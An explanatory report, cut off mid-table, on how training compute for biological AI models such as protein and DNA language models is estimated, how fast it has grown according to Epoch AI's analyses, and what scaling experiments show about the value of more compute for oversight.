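# Growth in training compute for biological AI models and the movement of leading models into industry

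## Biological models and how their training compute is measured

Biological models are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as the amino-acid sequences of proteins, DNA sequences or the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Scientists use them to predict how proteins fold and to design proteins that do not occur in nature. Interest grew quickly after 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals at CASP14, an international contest in predicting protein structures. Developers have since trained larger models on more data, which has steeply increased training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some observers therefore expect companies to produce a growing share of the leading biological models, as happened with language models such as GPT, and they use this expectation to judge whom governments need to oversee.

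### What the models take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model handles that string much as an ordinary language model handles text. *Transformer-based deep learning for predicting protein properties in the life sciences* compares an amino acid to a word and a whole protein to a sentence. During training, developers hide some of the amino acids, and the model learns to fill each gap by giving a probability for each amino acid that might belong there. ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), learned this way from about 250 million sequences, according to *DeepSecE*, a paper on predicting which proteins bacteria secrete.

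The model also turns each protein into a long list of numbers, which a researcher can feed to a small second model to predict, for example, whether the protein dissolves in water. By contrast, the model in *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* predicts each amino acid from the ones before it, so it can generate new sequences.

DNA models use a smaller alphabet, the four nucleotides A, C, G and T. DNABERT, for example, identifies features in a stretch of DNA that control how a cell uses its genes, such as promoters, where the cell starts copying a gene into RNA.

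Specialized protein models each do one job. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms, and gives a confidence score for the prediction.

These types overlap. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives the example of AlphaMissense, which adapts AlphaFold 2 to predict whether changing one amino acid will disrupt a protein's function. The survey also covers Galactica-120B, which was trained mostly on text but also on protein and gene databases. More recently, *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that combines language, protein sequence and protein structure.

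Biological models are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for good or harm. They already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some kinds could help a malicious actor develop pathogens that spread more easily or kill more people than known ones. He judges that most AI-enabled biological tools present limited risks.

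### Estimating compute from the model's design

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e23 FLOP means 10^23 operations. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is often abbreviated as FLOPS and easily confused with FLOP, the number of operations.

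Developers seldom publish the total, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. For most language models a short formula will do:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is the unit of data that a model processes, usually one amino acid in a protein model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two are in the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four are in the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations.

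xTrimoPGLM-100B is a good model to try this on, because its developers published a great deal about its training. It is a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. The review *Deep Learning for Genomics* places it after ESM-2, whose largest version has 15 billion. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, trained it on 1 trillion tokens, first to fill gaps and then also to continue sequences. The formula gives

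6 × 1e11 × 1e12 = 6e23 FLOP

Chen and colleagues also added up the matrix multiplications in each part of the network and got 6.2e23 FLOP. This is slightly higher than the short formula's estimate because the model has slightly more than 100 billion parameters and the formula leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each amino acid with the others in its window. Epoch AI also puts the model at around 6e23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released three years earlier.

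The token count is the easiest input to get wrong. The training data held about 200 billion amino acids, so training on 1 trillion tokens meant going through the data about five times on average. Using the dataset size in the formula, without counting the repeats, would give 1.2e23 FLOP, a fifth of the correct figure.

### Estimating compute from the chips

The other method ignores the model's design and looks at the machines:

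training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the training calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for one another.

For xTrimoPGLM-100B, Chen and colleagues used 96 servers with eight NVIDIA A100 chips each, 768 chips in all, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 1.4e7 seconds. The A100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2021) gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in FP16, the 16-bit number format of this training run. Running flat out for the whole period, the cluster would have performed

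768 × 1.4e7 seconds × 3.12e14 FLOP per second ≈ 3.4e24 FLOP

This is a ceiling. For it to match the 6e23 from the other method, utilization must have been about 18%.

Utilization of 18% looks low for xTrimoPGLM-100B. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives 20–60% for language models. A closer comparison is the Chinese and English language model from which xTrimoPGLM-100B borrows its training framework. *GLM-130B* (2022), the paper on that model, reports utilization of 32.5% on a cluster of the same size with the same chips.

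Much of the gap probably arises because the time between the start and end dates includes hours when the cluster was idle or lost work. Chen and colleagues mention numerous early failures caused by hardware problems. The earlier language model shows a smaller version of the same effect. Its developers had the cluster for 60 days and trained 130 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. That took about 3.1e23 FLOP, or 25% of the 1.2e24 FLOP the cluster could have performed at peak in that time, although the chips ran at 32.5% of peak while they were working. At 32.5%, xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed about 90 of its 163 days.

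The two methods are compatible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 18% utilization figure is just the value that makes them agree. Someone who knew only the chips and the training dates, and assumed the usual 30–50% utilization, would have estimated 1.0e24 to 1.7e24 FLOP, about two to three times too high.

### What makes the estimates uncertain

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can because utilization is usually a guess. The utilization field in its biology database was empty for all 368 models as of June 2025, and only 147 of them had any estimate of training compute.

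DNABERT shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions. Its developers trained it for about 25 days on eight NVIDIA 2080 Ti chips. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization and estimates 1.4e20 FLOP from the hardware and training time. Counting operations gives 8.1e19 FLOP, and the database records a figure in between, 1.1e20. The two estimates are close, but the operation count uses 110 million parameters, while another field in the same record lists 16 million. Using the smaller number would lower the count to about 1.2e19 FLOP.

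The short formula also assumes that every token passes through every parameter once, which is not true of many models. ProtT5-XXL, a protein language model with 11 billion parameters, has one half that processes the input sequence and another that generates the output sequence, so each token passes through only about half of the network. The formula gives 6.9e22 FLOP for this model, while Chen and colleagues count 3.7e22. They also count 5.1e22 for the largest ESM-2, compared with 7.8e22 from the formula, but nothing in that model's design explains the difference. The formula underestimates compute for structure predictors, which often feed their output back through the same layers several times. Each extra pass adds operations that the parameter count does not reflect.

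The hardware method can also produce errors, because one chip has several listed speeds. NVIDIA lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in FP16, 624 trillion for networks in which many parameters are zero, and 19.5 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Using the wrong figure can put an estimate off by a factor of two or sixteen.

Some disagreements are about what ought to count in the first place:

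- **Repeated work.** Large models often save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again, which adds roughly a second forward pass. Chen and colleagues trained with this setting on but left it out of their count. Including it would raise 6e23 to about 8e23.
- **Abandoned runs.** The JRC recommends leaving out experiments that do not feed into the final model, even when they consumed a lot of computing.
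- **Borrowed models.** Chen and colleagues built a structure predictor by attaching a folding module of about 90 million parameters to xTrimoPGLM-100B. The module alone is tiny. Epoch AI counts the compute of any pretrained model used as a component, which puts the combination above 6e23 FLOP.
- **Synthetic data.** Databases of protein structures predicted by AI now serve as training material for other models. The JRC would not count the compute that went into producing such data, though it acknowledges that the EU's AI Act points the other way.

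Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate, in either direction. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much tighter standard, letting developers use either method but only within an error margin of 30%, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported. A developer can meet that standard with its own logs, but a factor of 2 or 3 is a good result for an outsider working from a published paper.

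### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers report growth in training compute either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × log(2) / log(*g*). A factor of 9 is close to the first estimate for biological models, Epoch AI's range of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year. The two slower rates in the table give much longer doubling times.

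| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.8 months | about 59,000 times | 3.1 years |
| 3.7 | 6.4 months | about 690 times | 5.3 years |
| 2.2 | 10.5 months | about 52 times | 8.8 years |

An error in one model's compute estimate distorts a growth rate less when the rate is measured over a longer period. Suppose compute really grows 3.7 times a year, and an analyst calculates growth from an old model to a new one whose compute she has overestimated by a factor of 3. She would find growth of 4.6 times a year if the models were five years apart, and 6.4 times a year if they were two years apart. A short series that ends with one badly estimated model can therefore be quite misleading. This matters for biological models because xTrimoPGLM-100B stood far above nearly all the others in training compute for several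 years.

### From growing compute to oversight of companies

The argument that leads from these numbers to a policy has three links:

1. The training compute of biological models is growing fast.
2. That growth moves the frontier, meaning the models with the most training compute of their kind when published, into companies.
3. Oversight must therefore reach companies.

The claim about growth is a matter of measurement, and it depends on which models an analyst includes and over what years.

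The argument that leading biological models will move into companies rests on money and access to chips. It draws on the history of language models, where a handful of technology companies now produce the most advanced systems. However, the cost of a leading model rises only if compute grows faster than the price of computing falls. Halstead describes leading biological tools as relatively cheap to develop, with developers spread over many institutions and countries, and he expects cheaper computing and better algorithms to let more developers build them.

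A model's move "into companies" can mean that a company employs the scientists, supplies the chips or owns the finished model, and these may be different companies. For example, researchers from Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap Research developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, and they thanked the AI company Zhipu.AI for the computing resources.

The conclusion about oversight also assumes that the models trained with the most compute are the ones that matter for risk. The US government acted on a similar assumption in 2023, when an executive order set a reporting threshold of 1e23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Compute predicts ability well for chatbots, but Halstead regards it as an open question whether it does for biological tools, because they differ so much from one another. If a small specialized model can be as dangerous as a large one, monitoring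 the largest training runs will miss it. Open weights make oversight harder still, because most developers in this field let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards easily and cheaply, whoever trained the model.

Companies might need oversight even if biological models never move into industry. Epoch AI estimates that all known protein sequences total about 1.4 trillion tokens, while a leading general-purpose model trains on roughly 10 trillion. An AI company could add all of these sequences to the training data of its next chatbot, and most of that data would still be text.

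## What databases of models show about compute growth

Epoch AI has published the main estimates of how fast training compute for biological models is growing. In January 2024, it estimated growth of roughly ninefold a year. In 2025, using a larger dataset, it found slower recent growth of about 3.7 times a year for protein language models and 2.2 times for specialized protein models. The largest training runs published since 2023 fit the lower figures better.

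### The 2024 estimate

For its first study, Epoch AI collected nearly 100 models trained on biological sequences and plotted the training compute of 46 of them, published between 2018 and 2023. Compute varied so widely that a single exponential curve fitted the points badly, so Epoch AI dropped the models with the least compute in each 365-day period and fitted the curve to the rest. It saw no principled way to choose the cutoff, so it tried dropping the bottom 20%, 30% and 40%. The estimated growth ranged from 8.7 to 10.4 times a year, depending on the cutoff.

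The choice matters because small research groups keep publishing small models, however large the leading models become. These small models lower the curve wherever they cluster, so growth looks slower if they cluster in the later years and faster if they cluster in the early years. Even the modest difference between growth of 8.7 and 10.4 times a year compounds, multiplying compute over five years by about 50,000 at the lower rate and about 122,000 at the higher one.

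All three cutoffs also keep at least 60% of the models, so the curve describes the broad upper part of the field and is a poor measure of the frontier. If the largest model stayed at 1e23 FLOP for three years while ordinary models climbed from 1e19 to 1e22, the broad trend would show tenfold growth per year even though nobody had trained a larger model.

The way Epoch AI found its models may also have distorted its estimate of growth. It drew on popular downloads, benchmark leaderboards and surveys of protein language models. For historical context, it added notable entrants from CASP12 and CASP13, the structure-prediction contests of 2016 and 2018. The older end of the sample may therefore have leaned toward specialized structure predictors and the newer end toward language models, which tend to be larger. Epoch AI later found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much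 compute as the top specialized ones. If a sample shifted completely from one kind to the other over five years, that alone would multiply measured growth by 1.6 each year, so real growth of 6 times a year would look like 9.5. The 2024 study did not separate the two kinds, so it is hard to know how much the sample shifted.

### The 2025 reanalysis

By 2025 the dataset had grown to 361 models, of which 163 had compute estimates. Epoch AI split those 163 into 66 language models and 97 specialized models. It labels the language group's trend "protein language models", but the group also includes models trained on DNA or RNA.

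Within each group it kept only the "rolling top four", meaning every model that ranked among the four largest by training compute when it came out. This left 18 language models and 17 specialized ones, about a fifth of those with compute estimates. The 2025 figures therefore describe the frontier much more directly than the 2024 ones.

Epoch AI then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. Steady exponential growth appears as one straight line on such a scale:

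log C(t) = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, and b sets the growth rate. The alternative has one break, at a date T, after which the slope changes from b to c:

log C(t) = a + b × T + c × (t − T), for t later than T

The two lines meet at the break, so the growth rate can change there but compute cannot jump. Epoch AI tried every month with at least five models on each side as a possible break date and kept the one with the best score.

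For language models, the best-fitting break in the trend was in May 2021, after which training compute grew 3.7 times a year. For specialized models, it was in May 2022, after which compute grew 2.2 times a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced the expanded dataset for Epoch AI in 2025, described the same pattern as a substantial rise from 2017 to 2021 followed by a relative slowdown.

Epoch AI tested how much these results depended on individual models by repeating the whole analysis on 1,000 random samples drawn with replacement from its own data. The recent growth rate ranged from 2.0 to 6.0 times a year for language models and from 1.1 to 7.4 times a year for specialized models. Over three years, compute for language models would multiply by 8 at the lowest rate and by 216 at the highest. Compute for specialized models would multiply by 1.3 at the lowest rate and by about 400 at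 the highest, so the data are consistent with anything from near-stagnation to very fast growth.

### How firm the slowdown is

Epoch AI usually counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it was released. For biology, it used the top four because the largest model alone would have left only 11 data points in each group, while the top ten included models far from the frontier. Results for all three cutoffs are below, with intervals in brackets.

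| Models kept | Language models: break | Growth per year after break | Specialized models: break | Growth per year after break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest only | May 2021 | 4.0 (2.0–7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 (1.3–4.4) |
| Top 4 | May 2021 | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 (1.1–7.4) |
| Top 10 | September 2021 | 2.7 (0.7–8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 (0.3–22) |

The result for language models is fairly robust. The break stays in 2021, and growth stays between 2.7 and 4.0 times a year. The result for specialized models is much less robust. Their break moves by two years, and with the top ten, their compute appears to grow faster than that of language models instead of slower. The top-ten intervals for both groups include growth factors below 1, which would mean that compute is shrinking, so it is unclear whether compute in either group has been rising.

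The "largest only" row needs care because it lists only records, each larger than the last, so its growth rate can never fall below 1. It also does not account for the time since the latest record, so the estimate would not change if developers stopped scaling up altogether.

Whether there was a slowdown at all is a separate matter from its size. A line with a break will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the points. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to correct for this:

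BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

In this formula, k is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted line. A lower score is better. With 18 data points, each extra adjustable value adds about 2.9 points to the score, so including it is worthwhile only if the better fit lowers the score by more than that.

The line with a break scored 2.09 lower than the straight line for language models and 6.67 lower for specialized models. By the usual rules of thumb, a difference of 2 is weak evidence for a break and one above 6 is fairly strong. But the 90% intervals for the difference run from −37.04 to 4.18 for language models and from −39.0 to 4.05 for specialized models. Both include zero, where the two lines score equally well, and positive values, which favor the straight line. The data suggest a slowdown but don't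 rule out steady growth at a rate between the fast early one and the slower recent one.

The data are also thinner for models published before 2020. Epoch AI searched the literature systematically for later models, but included earlier ones only if their significance was established. If it missed some large early models, compute rose less steeply before the break than the data suggest, and the slowdown was smaller. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to have missed such models, since those trained with a lot of compute tend to attract attention. Still, some caution is warranted because the estimated break for language models comes only about a year after the change in coverage.

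A model's date can also be debatable. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI first dated AlphaFold 2 to November 2020 and later corrected this to July 2021. When a trend has only 17 or 18 points, moving one important model by that much can affect the estimated growth rate.

### Record training runs

The largest individual training runs provide another check on the growth rates. xTrimoPGLM-100B used the most training compute of any biological model in 2023, at about 6e23 FLOP. The true total may be higher, because its developers wrote that July that training was still going on. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07e24 FLOP for the largest version of its ESM3 model, which works with protein sequence, structure and function together.

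The next record came from DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a model with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The short formula gives

6 × 4e10 × 9.3e12 ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP

This is an approximation because the formula leaves out the extra computation that long stretches require. Brixi and colleagues trained first on stretches of 8,192 letters and then on stretches of up to a million.

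The largest published training run of 2026 with a known compute figure appears to be for EDEN, another family of DNA models. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest EDEN model, with 28 billion parameters, was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens using up to 1.95e24 FLOP. This is close enough to Evo 2's compute that the ranking could depend on the counting method. Applying the short formula to both models gives 1.6e24 FLOP for EDEN and a figure more than a third higher for Evo 2.

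Other recent models are well below the record for training compute. *ESMC*, the documentation for a family of protein language models from the nonprofit research organization Biohub, gives 2.37e23 FLOP for the largest version, which has 6 billion parameters. Biohub released it openly in May 2026, but *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12* had already described models in the family with up to 6 billion parameters. Quorum-7B, described in *CausalOmics-10T*, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 trillion DNA letters. Even if each letter counted as a token, one pass through that data would take only about 5.5e22 FLOP.

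| Model | First published | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Record at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 2019–2020 | total unclear; roughly 2e20 per pass through the data | short formula | unclear |
| ProtT5-XXL | July 2020 | 3.7e22 to 6.9e22 | detailed count; short formula | probably |
| ESM-2 (15B) | July 2022 | 5.1e22 to 7.8e22 | detailed count; short formula | probably |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | July 2023 | 6.2e23 | detailed count | yes |
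| ESM3 (98B) | June 2024 | 1.1e24 | developer's figure | yes |
| ESMC (6B) | December 2024 | 2.4e23 | developer's figure | no |
| Evo 2 (40B) | February 2025 | 2.2e24 | short formula | yes |
| EDEN (28B) | January 2026 | up to 1.95e24 | developers' figure | probably not |

The ESM-1b entry assumes 250 million sequences averaging 200 amino acids each. The model's developers will have trained it on the data many times over, so the real number of amino acids processed in training is higher.

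The records rose in uneven steps. By the detailed counts, compute increased 1.4 times in the two years from ProtT5-XXL to ESM-2, 12 times in the next year with xTrimoPGLM-100B, and 3.6 times in the 19 months after that to Evo 2. A growth rate fitted to so few steps depends heavily on the start and end points chosen.

Small rounding errors can also matter, at least near a legal threshold. Brixi and colleagues also trained a smaller Evo 2 on 2.4 trillion tokens and call it a 7-billion-parameter model. *C3P* (2026), a paper on models of bacterial gene regulation, gives its actual size as 6.5 billion. The formula gives 1.01e23 FLOP with 7 billion parameters, just above the 1e23 reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and 9.4e22 with 6.5 billion, just below it. For the original Evo, which also has 6.5 billion parameters, *C3P* uses the rounded 7 billion because an earlier estimate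 had done so.

### Testing the growth rates against Evo 2

Evo 2 makes it possible to check the 2024 estimate against something that happened afterwards. xTrimoPGLM-100B set the record at about 6e23 FLOP in July 2023. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) dates the Evo 2 preprint to 19 February 2025, 19 months later. If the record had grown by a factor of g each year, it would have reached

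6e23 × g^(19/12)

by then. The table compares this with the 2.2e24 FLOP of Evo 2.

| Assumed growth per year | Projected record, February 2025 | Projection divided by Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (2024 estimate) | 2e25 | 9 |
| 6.0 (top of the 2025 interval) | 1e25 | 4.6 |
| 3.7 (2025 estimate) | 5e24 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 (bottom of the 2025 interval) | 1.8e24 | 0.8 |

The actual increase works out at about 2.3 times a year. Growth of 9 times a year would overestimate the total increase by a factor of 9, far more than the likely error in either compute estimate. Growth of 3.7 times a year would overestimate it by a factor of about 2, which is within the margin of error that Epoch AI allows for even its most confident estimates.

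xTrimoPGLM-100B may have been an outlier, which would make growth measured from it look slow. Starting instead from ESM-2 in July 2022 gives growth of 3.7 to 4.3 times a year, depending on the compute figure used for ESM-2, and this matches the 2025 estimate well. Starting from ProtT5-XXL in July 2020 gives only 2.1 to 2.4 times a year. The choice of starting point therefore changes the estimate by nearly a factor of two, but all three give growth well below nine times a year.

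The comparison tests the 2024 estimate more fairly than the 2025 one. Epoch AI published its ninefold figure a year before Evo 2 appeared. But it calculated the 3.7 figure in 2025 and may already have had Evo 2 in its data, in which case some agreement would be expected.

The record seems not to have risen for at least a year after February 2025. In March 2026, when *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper, the press release *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026) still called Evo 2 the largest foundation model for biology. A developer's publicity is weak evidence, but the known figures are consistent with the claim. If it is right, the record rose by a factor of 3.7 in the 32 months from July 2023, or about 1.6 times a year. Growth of 3.7 times a year from Evo 2 onwards would produce a model of about 2.5e25 FLOP by December 2026, more than ten times the compute of any published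 biological run with a known figure.

### The gap between biology and the rest of AI

Ninefold annual growth would have made biology one of the fastest-scaling areas of AI. Epoch AI's 2024 study put growth over the same period at about tenfold a year for language models, fivefold for frontier models of all kinds and fourfold for vision models. The study's main text calls growth in biology comparable to that of language models, which fits these figures, but an appendix calls it notably faster.

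The 2025 estimates reverse the comparison, because 3.7 and 2.2 are both below 5. If those estimates are right, biological models are falling further behind the frontier of AI as a whole, even though their own compute is growing quickly.

Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that the largest biological training runs were about a hundredth the size of frontier AI training runs. If training compute kept growing 5 times a year for frontier AI and 3.7 times a year for biological models, the gap would widen by about 35% a year and double in a little over two years. If compute for biological models instead grew nine times a year, they would close a hundredfold gap in about eight years. These projections assume that old growth rates continue, so they mainly show how much the result depends on the growth estimate used for biological models.

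The largest AI companies could set a new training compute record for biological models without building any new computing capacity. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that Meta and Google DeepMind, both leading developers of protein models at the time, regularly used ten or a hundred times as much compute on models for other purposes. A decision by one such company could therefore raise the record far above its trend. It is less clear whether the extra compute would make the model much more useful, and Epoch AI suspects that the quality and supply of data limit biological models more than compute does.

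### What the databases miss

More than half of the models in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis had no compute estimate, so the growth rates do not include them. The analysis used 163 estimates, more than the 147 Epoch AI counted in June 2025, so the growth rates are based on a changing set of records.

Coverage of models has since improved much more than coverage of compute. For the February 2026 census, Epoch AI found about 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases and used language models to filter them. It identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. It had compute estimates, ranging from 1e17 to 1e24 FLOP, for only a small subset, and did not calculate a new growth rate, partly because the models vary so much in design. The search also excluded 165 papers that Epoch AI would have had to buy individually. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) uses a different dataset,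 of 480 models, so the number of biological models depends on what each organization counts.

Unpublished models are a more serious problem for estimates of the frontier. Epoch AI finds models mainly through papers and acknowledges that it has limited insight into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. For example, Boltz, which develops models of molecular structure, has signed agreements with Pfizer to train models on the drug company's private data, according to NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Epoch AI argues that large models attract attention, which is true of models that developers announce but gives little reason to expect that it would find a model that a company has good commercial reasons to keep quiet about.

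Databases that omit company models would make growth at the frontier look slower than it is. If companies have also become more secretive since 2021, that could explain some of the apparent slowdown.

The estimate of ninefold growth would hold only if someone had trained an undisclosed model of about 2e25 FLOP by February 2025. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 1e24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, so a run twenty times larger would probably have cost more than $100 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would be a remarkable sum for a drug company to spend on one unannounced model. For the estimate of 3.7 times a year to hold, a run of 5e24 FLOP would be enough. That is a little over twice the compute used for Evo 2, and a company could plausibly have done such a run without outsiders noticing.

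## What scaling experiments show about the value of more compute

Developers will keep paying for larger training runs only if the resulting models do something better. Researchers test this in scaling experiments, which compare models of different sizes. Biological models reliably get better at filling in missing amino acids as they get larger, and recent larger models also predict structure better and generate a wider variety of proteins. But medium-sized models predict how mutations affect a protein at least as well as large ones.

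### Prediction error and usefulness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers usually measure the error as loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, found this law for models that predict each amino acid from the ones before it:

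loss = 8.251 × C^(−0.027)

Here C is training compute in FLOP. Because the exponent is so small, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 6%, or by 7.5% for models that fill gaps. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of amino acids the model is still choosing between. Random guessing would give 20. The formula gives a perplexity of about 9.4 at 1e21 FLOP and 8.2 at 1e22.

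These gains are small but predictable, so a developer can forecast the loss of a large model before paying for it. The developer can't forecast this way whether biologists will find the model more useful. Biologists want to know whether a protein will fold, bind its target or still work after a mutation, and a lower loss helps only if the patterns the model has learned are relevant to those questions. The machine-learning blogger arogozhnikov argues that text models had an advantage here because people had already written about almost every problem the models would face, whereas protein sequences come with no such commentary.

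### How to spend a compute budget

Cheng and colleagues trained more than 300 protein language models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They set seven compute budgets between 1e18 and 1e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Larger models trained on fewer tokens within the same budget, so at each budget one model size gave the lowest loss.

With ten times the compute, the best gap-filling protein model has about 6 times the parameters and trains on 1.7 times the tokens. For protein models that predict the next amino acid, parameters increase about 4 times and tokens about 3 times. For text models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which draws on more than 400 models, recommends increasing both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2.

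Cheng and colleagues tested their scaling law by training a 10.7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, but on about a quarter as many tokens. After light fine-tuning, the new model beat ESM-2 on seven of eight tasks. Results for three of the tasks are below, along with those of a much smaller model from the same study.

| Task (higher scores are better) | Small model, 470M parameters, 3.0e20 FLOP | ESM-2, 3B parameters, 1.7e22 FLOP | New model, 10.7B parameters, 1.7e22 FLOP |
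|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Classifying the type of fold | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Predicting fluorescence | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

More compute clearly improved contact prediction. On fluorescence prediction, however, the small model scored slightly higher than ESM-2, which was trained with 56 times as much compute. The new model's lead over ESM-2 is weaker evidence for the scaling law than it seems, because Cheng and colleagues also trained their model on more varied data.

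### Where larger models did better

The most direct laboratory test comes from ProGen3, a family of protein-generating models from the company Profluent. Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues trained versions with up to 46 billion parameters and made some of the generated proteins in the laboratory (*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, 2025). Cells typically produced these proteins about as well as natural proteins from the same families, regardless of model size.

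Larger models generated a wider variety of proteins. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) reports that the 46-billion-parameter model generated 59% more distinct proteins than the 3-billion version and 198% more than the 339-million version. Going from 339 million to 3 billion parameters therefore raised variety by 87%, while the next, larger jump to 46 billion raised it by 59%. Larger models also improved more from training on laboratory measurements. After this training, the largest model's correlation with measured fitness, meaning how well a protein does its job, rose from 33.1% to 67.3%. Profluent has a commercial interest in these results, and it would be good to see another group repeat them.

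Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, which covers models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, gives the clearest evidence that knowledge of protein structure improves with compute. Biohub used a series of smaller models to forecast how well the full-size ones would identify contacts between amino acids, and the forecasts were accurate. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Biohub calls these "non-diminishing returns", but that is true only on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so it takes more additional compute than the last.

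Biohub also points out that the 300-million-parameter ESMC performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, and that the 600-million version rivals the 3-billion ESM-2. This makes ESMC cheaper to run, but it was no cheaper to train. All three versions trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, about six times as many as ESM-2. By the short formula, the smallest took 1.1e22 FLOP, nearly three times as much as the ESM-2 model it matches. (Biohub's page lists 1.26e22 FLOP for all three sizes, which can be right only for the smallest.)

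ESMFold2, a structure predictor released in May 2026, is built on the largest ESMC. Biohub (2026) reports that it predicts how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3, even without an alignment, the set of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast with Biohub's head of science, attributes this to antibodies mutating too fast to leave useful alignments, which gives an edge to a model that has learned general patterns from billions of other proteins. With alignments, ESMFold2 also ranked first at predicting interactions between proteins in general.

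Biohub then used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the compact designs and 15–29% of the antibody-like ones worked. ESMFold2 also became more accurate when it made many predictions and selected the one with the highest confidence, so extra compute can help after training as well.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from ESMC's size. A fair test would attach the same structure predictor to the two smaller versions and compare the results. Latent Space notes that the training data also included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so part of ESMFold2's performance comes from an earlier specialized model.

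ESM3 used more training compute than either ProGen3 or ESMC, but there is less public evidence of what that compute achieved. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) lists versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. It attributes the training compute of 1.07e24 FLOP to the smallest version, which would have needed only about 6.5e21 FLOP to train on the 771 billion tokens the paper cites. The figure fits the largest version if that model trained on the data about 2.4 times. arogozhnikov finds ESM3's results on mutations unimpressive and takes them as a sign that even very large models don't recover from the decline described below. The results wouldn't support that conclusion if they came from the freely downloadable version, which has only 1.4 billion parameters.

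### The plateau in predicting mutation effects

ProteinGym is a public collection of laboratory experiments, each measuring the effects of many mutations in one protein. Models rank the mutations without being trained on the measurements. The score is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model's ranking matches the experiment and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Pascal Notin, who led the paper introducing the ProteinGym benchmark, asked in a later post whether protein language models had hit a "scaling wall". According to arogozhnikov's summary, he found that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after about 5 billion in several families of models. Even simple methods that combine alignments with protein structures outperform models with billions of parameters. Evo 2 is near the bottom of the leaderboard despite its record training compute, though its developers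 trained it on whole genomes, and predicting effects on proteins is only one of its purposes.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the same decline in three families:

| Family | Better at ranking mutations | Worse |
|---|---|---|
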